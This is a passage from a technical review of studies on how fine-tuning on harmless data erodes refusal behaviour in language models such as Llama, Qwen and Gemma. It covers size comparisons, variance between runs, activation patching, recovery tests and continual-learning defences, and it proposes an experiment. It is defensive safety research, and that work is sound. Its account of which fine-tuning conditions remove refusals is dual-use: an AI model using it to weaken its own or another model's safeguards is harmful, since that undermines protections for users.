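Models usually start at different levels, however. Suppose a small model starts at 40% accuracy, a large one starts at 60%, and both train until they reach 65%. The small model has to gain 25 points and the large one only 5. If both had to gain the same amount instead, they would end with different scores. Kim and colleagues' results also show that equal performance does not guarantee equal erosion, even in a single model. It would be fairer to search for good settings at each size and then compare the lowest ASR each model can achieve at a given level of performance.

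Another option is to compare models that have moved the same distance from their original weights. Kim and colleagues found that ASR tended to rise with this distance. Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights equally, which halves the distance, brought ASR below 3%.

But "equal distance" can mean that both models move the same total distance or that each weight moves equally far. In the earlier calculation for random updates, the damage to a model ten times as large would be a tenth as great under the first definition and the same under the second. A researcher could therefore create a size trend just by choosing one definition over the other.

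Distance also leaves out direction, so two updates of equal length can affect safety very differently. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to all 6.7 billion weights of Llama-2-7B moves the model a distance of about 330. The fine-tuned models of Kim and colleagues moved less than 10, yet some had an ASR above 40%. If both distances cover all the weights, fine-tuning did serious damage over a far shorter distance than was needed with random noise.

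Matching can also remove the effect a researcher wants to study. A larger model might keep its refusals because it can learn a new task with smaller changes to its weights. Matching by distance would hide that protection, while matching by performance would preserve it. Equal settings come closest to actual use if customers keep a provider's defaults at every size. No study of harmless data appears to have compared model sizes in all three ways, so it is unknown whether better matching would resolve the conflict between the Qwen and Gemma results.

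### Models in one family differ in more than size

Developers change more than the number of parameters between models in a family. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by distillation from a larger model, but trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. It also trained the larger models on more text, using 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens in order of model size. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 14 trillion for the largest.

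Tokens per parameter may matter because, as Marek and colleagues found, a model pretrained for longer has less spare capacity and forgets more. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 18 trillion tokens. If every Qwen2.5 model saw all of them, the approximate ratios are:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Which lost more on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion) | 12,000 | 2,600 | Smaller |
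| Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) | 2,000 | 1,000 | Smaller, in English |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) | 770 | 870 | Larger |
| Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) | 290 | 150 | Larger |

In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the smaller model was trained on more tokens per parameter and lost more safety. In Gemma 2, the two models have similar ratios, and which is higher depends on whether the parameters that store the vocabulary are counted. Spare capacity would therefore give the larger Gemma 2 model little advantage, which could explain why that family does not follow the Qwen trend, but not why the larger model lost more. Llama 2 counts against the idea, because the larger model had about half as many tokens per parameter and still lost more safety in He and colleagues' experiments. The idea remains a hypothesis, because it rests on only four families and the pattern was noticed after the results were known.

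Distillation explains less of the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues suggested it as a reason for Gemma-2's trend on harmful data. But Google distilled both of the Gemma-2 models that Farn and colleagues compared, so distillation alone can't explain a difference between them, although the smaller one differed more in size from its teacher. Google also distilled the Gemma 3 models, and the smaller of those lost more safety in English.

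Safety training can vary between sizes too. Google trained Gemma 2 on answers written mostly by a larger model, used a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and averaged several versions trained with different settings. If such steps produced more thorough refusals at one size than another, a size comparison would partly measure the quality of the safety training, and experiments on released models can't separate that from the effect of size.

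### One model per size cannot separate size from chance

Even models with the same size, data and training method can differ in safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 150 models with 1 billion parameters failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs for each mixture and two runs of the same safety training for each pretrained model.

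A single model's rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data mixture. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points. When the researchers ranked two data mixtures using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time. The mixture accounted for 49% of the variance between models. The rest was random, with 32% due to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training.

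If each of two models has an error of 3.44 points, the difference between them has an error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps larger than roughly 10 points. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned each model with three seeds, but this measures only the randomness of fine-tuning. They used one released model of each size, from one pretraining run.

These figures can't be applied directly to erosion, because Chang and colleagues measured safety after safety training, not how much of it later fine-tuning removed. Their models also failed to refuse about 53% of the time, and rates near 50% vary most in percentage points. If log-odds vary by the same amount at lower rates, an error of 3.44 points at 53% corresponds to about 1.2 points at 10%. Two models with rates near 10% would still often differ by 2 or 3 points, about as much as fine-tuning raised the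 HEx-PHI rate of Qwen2.5-7B. Chance could therefore explain the conflict between Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. Chance is much less likely to explain the English result in Gemma-3, where the smaller model's compliance rose by 35 points.

The study reports no comparable error for its smaller models, but it does report the correlation between separate pretraining runs in which requests the models failed to refuse. This was 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at 1 billion. Models from the same pretraining run had correlations of at least 0.98 at every size. Differences between runs therefore persisted up to 1 billion parameters, but most models in the size comparisons are larger than that.

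A standard formula gives the number of pretraining runs per size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, using a 5% significance test:

m ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

If σ is 3.44 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about eight runs at each size, and detecting a difference of 10 points takes two. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single pretraining run with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Eight such runs would take about 120,000 processor hours for that size alone.

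## Which experiments separate the explanations better than size alone?

Models of different sizes also differ in many other ways, whereas an experiment on a single model can change one thing at a time. Researchers have varied the harmless data, copied internal states from a safe model into a damaged one, and counted the examples needed to bring refusals back. Their results explain more about how refusals fail than any size trend does, but most of the experiments used small models.

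### What a hundred harmless examples do

Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned all six versions on 100 Alpaca examples for about 25 gradient steps. The ASR rose from 0–7% to 59.6–85.7%.

These are the results for the versions with the most safety training. Knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%:

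| Model and measure | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ASR | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, knowledge | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen, ASR | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen, knowledge | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Llama lost about 42% of its margin above guessing on other skills early in fine-tuning, so Guo and colleagues' description of this loss as mild fits Qwen but not Llama. The timing of the losses is better evidence that safety and knowledge fail separately. Most of the safety loss came within the first 100 examples, while knowledge kept falling until Llama was almost guessing. With LoRA, Llama's attack success rate reached 31.2% after 5,000 examples, but its knowledge did not fall. A general loss of earlier learning can't explain that result, although forgetting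 that specifically affects refusals could.

Testing that possibility requires a skill that the model learned as recently as its refusals. Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on science questions and on news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The science questions make a poor comparison because both models already answered more than 92% of them correctly. Training on the news articles raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples then lowered it to 37.9. Qwen therefore lost a fifth of that gain, but about two-thirds of its refusals. This is only one skill in one model, but it suggests that refusals are unusually fragile.

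Guo and colleagues attribute LoRA's protection to its restricted updates, which disturb the last layers less. A learning rate that was low for LoRA may also have contributed. It was four times their rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines recommends ten times.

The study covers only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

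### Low-conflict data still do damage

Guo and colleagues tested the gradient-overlap explanation by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Training the three Llama versions on these examples gave attack success rates of 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Selecting examples by the method in *Benign Samples Matter!* gave 61.8% to 70.6%. Avoiding gradient conflict usually reduced the damage to safety training but never prevented it.

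However, neither ranking took refusals into account, and He and colleagues' ranking of Alpaca identified safe examples only after it did so. The new results are therefore evidence that overlap with harmful answers isn't the whole cause, but they don't test a measure that also includes conflict with refusals.

### Is the refusal still there?

Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had erased the tendency to refuse by decoding the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the last. They compared the highest score among words that begin a refusal with the highest score among words that begin an answer. The signal to refuse remained after fine-tuning, and its score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for answering rose earlier and ended higher.

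They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the model chooses its first word. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and answering. However, copying this layer would restore the first word almost regardless of where the damage was, because only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication separate its activations from the word scores.

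The results from earlier layers are more useful. Copying activations there restored less, which suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model undo part of the repair. But the later layers also use the rest of the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged.

Starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, without any training. In the version of Llama with the most safety training, it cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, as shallow alignment predicts. In the version with 256 extra safety examples, it cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning therefore damaged more than the opening of that model's responses, unless "I'm sorry" is too weak an opening to make a model refuse.

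### What quick recovery can prove

Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. After those 50 examples, Llama's knowledge score was still only 28% to 33%, less than half of its original level. The safety examples restored refusals without restoring knowledge, but the researchers did not test whether a few knowledge examples would restore knowledge.

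Such a quick recovery is evidence against erasure, but other skills can return quickly too. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To check whether the model still held the facts, they retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they retrained it at the end of the training on new people.

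The split makes this a strong test, because nothing in the retraining half reveals the birthday of a person in the other half. Zheng and colleagues also made Llama-2-7B-Chat unsafe with ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, then restored refusals to about 99% with ten new ones. This is a weaker test, because "refuse requests like these" is a general rule that ten examples might teach even to a model that had forgotten it completely.

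Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals by training for ten epochs on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. In models that had undergone benign fine-tuning on conversation summaries, this cut the attack success rate from 30.9% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 18.5% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's rate before any fine-tuning was 23.6%, so the example must have taught it some new refusals as well as restoring old ones. The gradient of one general refusal closely resembled the average gradient of many, which would explain why a single example is enough for both.

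The usual control for this problem is to measure savings, meaning how much faster a learner acquires something the second time:

savings = 1 − n_again / n_first

Here n_again is the number of training steps a fine-tuned model needs to recover its refusals, and n_first is the number a model without safety training needs to learn them. If the numbers were 10 and 100, savings would be 90%, which would be good evidence of surviving memory. If both were 10, savings would be zero, and quick recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) lists never-exposed models among the reference conditions researchers have used. The recovery studies on refusals appear to lack this control. Savings might well be small, since pretrained models can already continue a refusal once it has started.

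Repairs that use no refusal examples avoid the problem because they can't teach a model to refuse. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats part of the weight change from fine-tuning as noise and removes it. This restored refusals and other damaged skills in Llama models, although the researchers set the method's threshold without any safety data. This recovery is better evidence that refusals survive in the weights than recovery that uses refusal examples. But the repair undoes part of the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which explanation accounts for the damage.

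Recovery doesn't separate forgetting from gradient overlap either, because overlap can produce forgetting that reverses itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained models on new facts alone and watched old facts disappear and partly return, before fading again more slowly. Their simplified model explains the initial collapse. If h is the internal state for an old fact, then

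dh/dt ≈ −α δ

where α measures how much the inputs for old and new facts have in common, and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old state moves in the same direction, which hides the old facts without destroying the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts, training reverses most of the shift. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up throughout, and these cause the lasting loss.

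The collapse happened only when the new answers were concentrated in one part of the model's vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning may meet a similar condition, because almost none of its examples refuse the request. This inference extends the argument of Palit and colleagues, who studied facts, not refusals. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) also makes the explanations harder to separate, because it treats shallow alignment as the reason some forgetting is reversible.

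### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning erodes safety because of the process itself or because the data is new to the model. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, using five random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than it did with the original answers. On the Dolly questions, safety improved after one epoch but ended slightly worse than before training.

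This largely rules out the mechanics of training, such as LoRA and compressing the weights to 4 bits, as the cause. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content or a new format causes the erosion. They did not expect the datasets to teach the model much new knowledge, since it could already answer general questions.

The result fits all three explanations, for a simple mathematical reason. If a model samples answers y to a request x from its own probabilities π, the average gradient is

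Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

At the start of training, the model's own answers push the weights in no particular direction. These smaller updates mean less forgetting, less change to the opening tokens and less movement in a harmful direction. To separate these possible causes of safety loss, a researcher could give each outside answer an opening in the model's own words. If unfamiliar openings cause most of the damage, the new openings would prevent most of it.

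The benefit of self-generated data may also depend on model size. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which safety training weakens reasoning. At five model scales, training models on responses they had just generated balanced safety and reasoning better than training on outside responses, and the gains were largest in the smaller models. If harmless fine-tuning works similarly, training on outside responses should erode safety most in small models.

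### Does a successful remedy confirm the diagnosis?

Alssum and colleagues treat safety erosion as forgetting and tested six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. They gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless data with each method. These are the attack success rates after training on maths and on code:

| Method | How it works | Maths | Code |
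|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays refusals and adds a brief unlearning step to each update | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Replays harmful requests and matches the safe model's output scores | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each step that conflicts with refusals | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps internal states on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 4.3% |
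| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and fine-tuning | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights most important for safety | 44.8% | 8.7% |

Success with replay is weak evidence of forgetting, because training on refusals should produce refusals whatever had weakened them. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), for example, models trained on repeated mathematics solutions lost 13.1 points more in later training than expected from other models. Replaying a small amount of the model's earlier training text cut the extra loss to 1.1 points, even though the cause was how the model had first learned the skill.

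In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) found that replaying more safety examples reduced harmfulness more. They added randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and scored the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's responses from 0 to 4. With 50 safety examples the score fell only from 2.37 to 2.16, and with 1,000 it fell to 0.57. Deliberate refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safety example. Yet Zhang and colleagues needed only one refusal example when they used it after fine-tuning. Refusal seems to depend heavily on what a model learned last, which suggests that fine-tuning switches it off rather than gradually erasing it.

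Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that replay can do. Supervised replay trains a model on supplied refusals and helpful answers, while distillation only matches the original model's output scores on the same examples. They fine-tuned two models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. These are the average results over three orders of the tasks:

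| Training | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B, harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Supervised replay left Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, so it must have taught the model new refusals. It also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests in this test, which resemble harmful ones. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, so it is a better way to check whether safety can survive fine-tuning.

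The models' internal activations support this reading. The researchers found a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and removed it from Llama's activations. This eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Supervised replay had apparently taught the model to refuse through a different mechanism. The low attack success rate alone would not distinguish these new refusals from the original ones.

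Ordinary fine-tuning also cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 72.4% to 11.1%. The model became more likely to answer in general, as we would expect if fine-tuning had changed how it begins its responses. Losing the ability to recognise harm explains the drop less naturally, since Llama had refused harmless requests while it still had that ability.

Some of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested cannot simply teach refusals. Learning without Forgetting uses no safety data, yet it kept the ASR below 5%. A-GEM uses the gradient s of stored refusals only to correct the customer's gradient g. When the two conflict, it replaces g with

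g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

The new gradient satisfies g′ · s = 0, so a small step does not change the loss on the stored refusals. Its success shows that protecting existing refusals is enough, without teaching new ones. But it does not explain why the gradients conflict. Small steps can raise the loss on refusals only when the gradients conflict, so forgetting and shallow alignment would both involve this conflict.

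Elastic Weight Consolidation comes closest to testing the idea that fine-tuning overwrites important weights. It adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where Fᵢ is the importance of weight i for safety and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its ASR of 44.8% after maths training is surprising if overwriting such weights causes the damage. But the method rates each weight separately, so it can miss a harmful combination of small changes to many weights. A remedy's failure can therefore mislead as easily as its success.

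Choosing different training data also makes it hard to separate the explanations, because it can change several possible causes at once. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 on examples with moderate gradients reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 18.5% to 4.3%. Leaving out examples with large gradients makes the updates smaller, but it may also reduce overlap and protect the opening tokens.

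### Repeating the tests at several sizes

A better experiment would combine these tests and run them at several model sizes. The design and predictions below are original to this reference.

The researchers would start with four pretrained models from one family, ranging from about 1 to 70 billion parameters. They would train each on the same safety data until all four refused the same share of harmful requests. In the same stage, they would teach the models two invented habits, such as opening every answer about geography with one made-up phrase and ending every answer about music with another. The models would then have learned to refuse and picked up both habits equally recently. The harmless data used for later fine-tuning would avoid the subjects that trigger any of these three behaviors.

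Each model would then train separately on four kinds of harmless data:

- examples with high gradient overlap, which the researchers would rank afresh at every size using both harmful answers and refusals
- examples with low overlap, with similar lengths and starting losses
- the model's own answers to the same questions
- outside answers that begin with the model's own opening words

Training on outside answers would stop once the model reached a set level of performance on the new task, the same for every dataset and size. A model has little to learn from its own answers, so training on them would run for the same number of steps. Within each size, training on every dataset would start from the same weights, so accidents of pretraining would affect all four results alike. That is the main advantage over comparing one small model with one large one.

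The researchers would measure changes in refusals as log-odds and also measure refusals of harmless requests. Throughout training, they would record gradient overlap and the change in the model's predictions at each token. They would measure recovery in training steps, because the number of examples needed may not differ between model sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that one example restored safety within ten epochs in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on harmful data. To measure savings, the researchers would use a copy of each model without safety training as the baseline.

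| Measurement | Forgetting | Shallow alignment | Gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented habits | Both fade along with refusals, and less in larger models | The opening habit fades and the closing habit lasts, at every size | Each fades as far as its gradients conflict with the new data |
| High- and low-overlap data | Similar damage if the updates are equally large | Damage depends on how unfamiliar the openings are | High-overlap data do much more damage at every size |
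| The model's own answers | Little damage | Little damage | Little damage |
| Outside answers with the model's own openings | Almost as much damage as other outside answers | Little damage | Damage depends on the remaining overlap |
| Change at each token | Spread through the response | Largest at the opening, at every size | No fixed pattern |
| Savings in recovery | Near zero if fine-tuning erased refusals, and higher in larger models | High at every size, unless refusing is just as quick to learn from scratch | No fixed pattern |
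| Effect of model size | The same for refusals as for the habits | None, unless fine-tuning changes the openings less in larger models | Disappears if overlap is equal at every size |

The experiment with invented habits would separate forgetting from shallow alignment most clearly. If both habits faded as fast as refusals, refusals would have no special weakness. If only the opening habit faded, a behaviour's position in the response would matter more than how recently the model had learned it. Training on the model's own answers would reveal any damage from the training process itself, but it would not separate the explanations.

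A correlation between gradient overlap and erosion could have another cause, so the overlap explanation needs a further experiment. Researchers could choose new datasets whose overlap is the same at every model size. If larger models kept more of their refusals on the original datasets but lose that advantage on the new ones, lower overlap was probably the reason for it. If the advantage remains, something else about larger models is protecting them.

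The full design is expensive, but testing only the two smallest models could show whether the invented habits and matched openings work as intended. Measuring a trend across sizes would still require the larger models.
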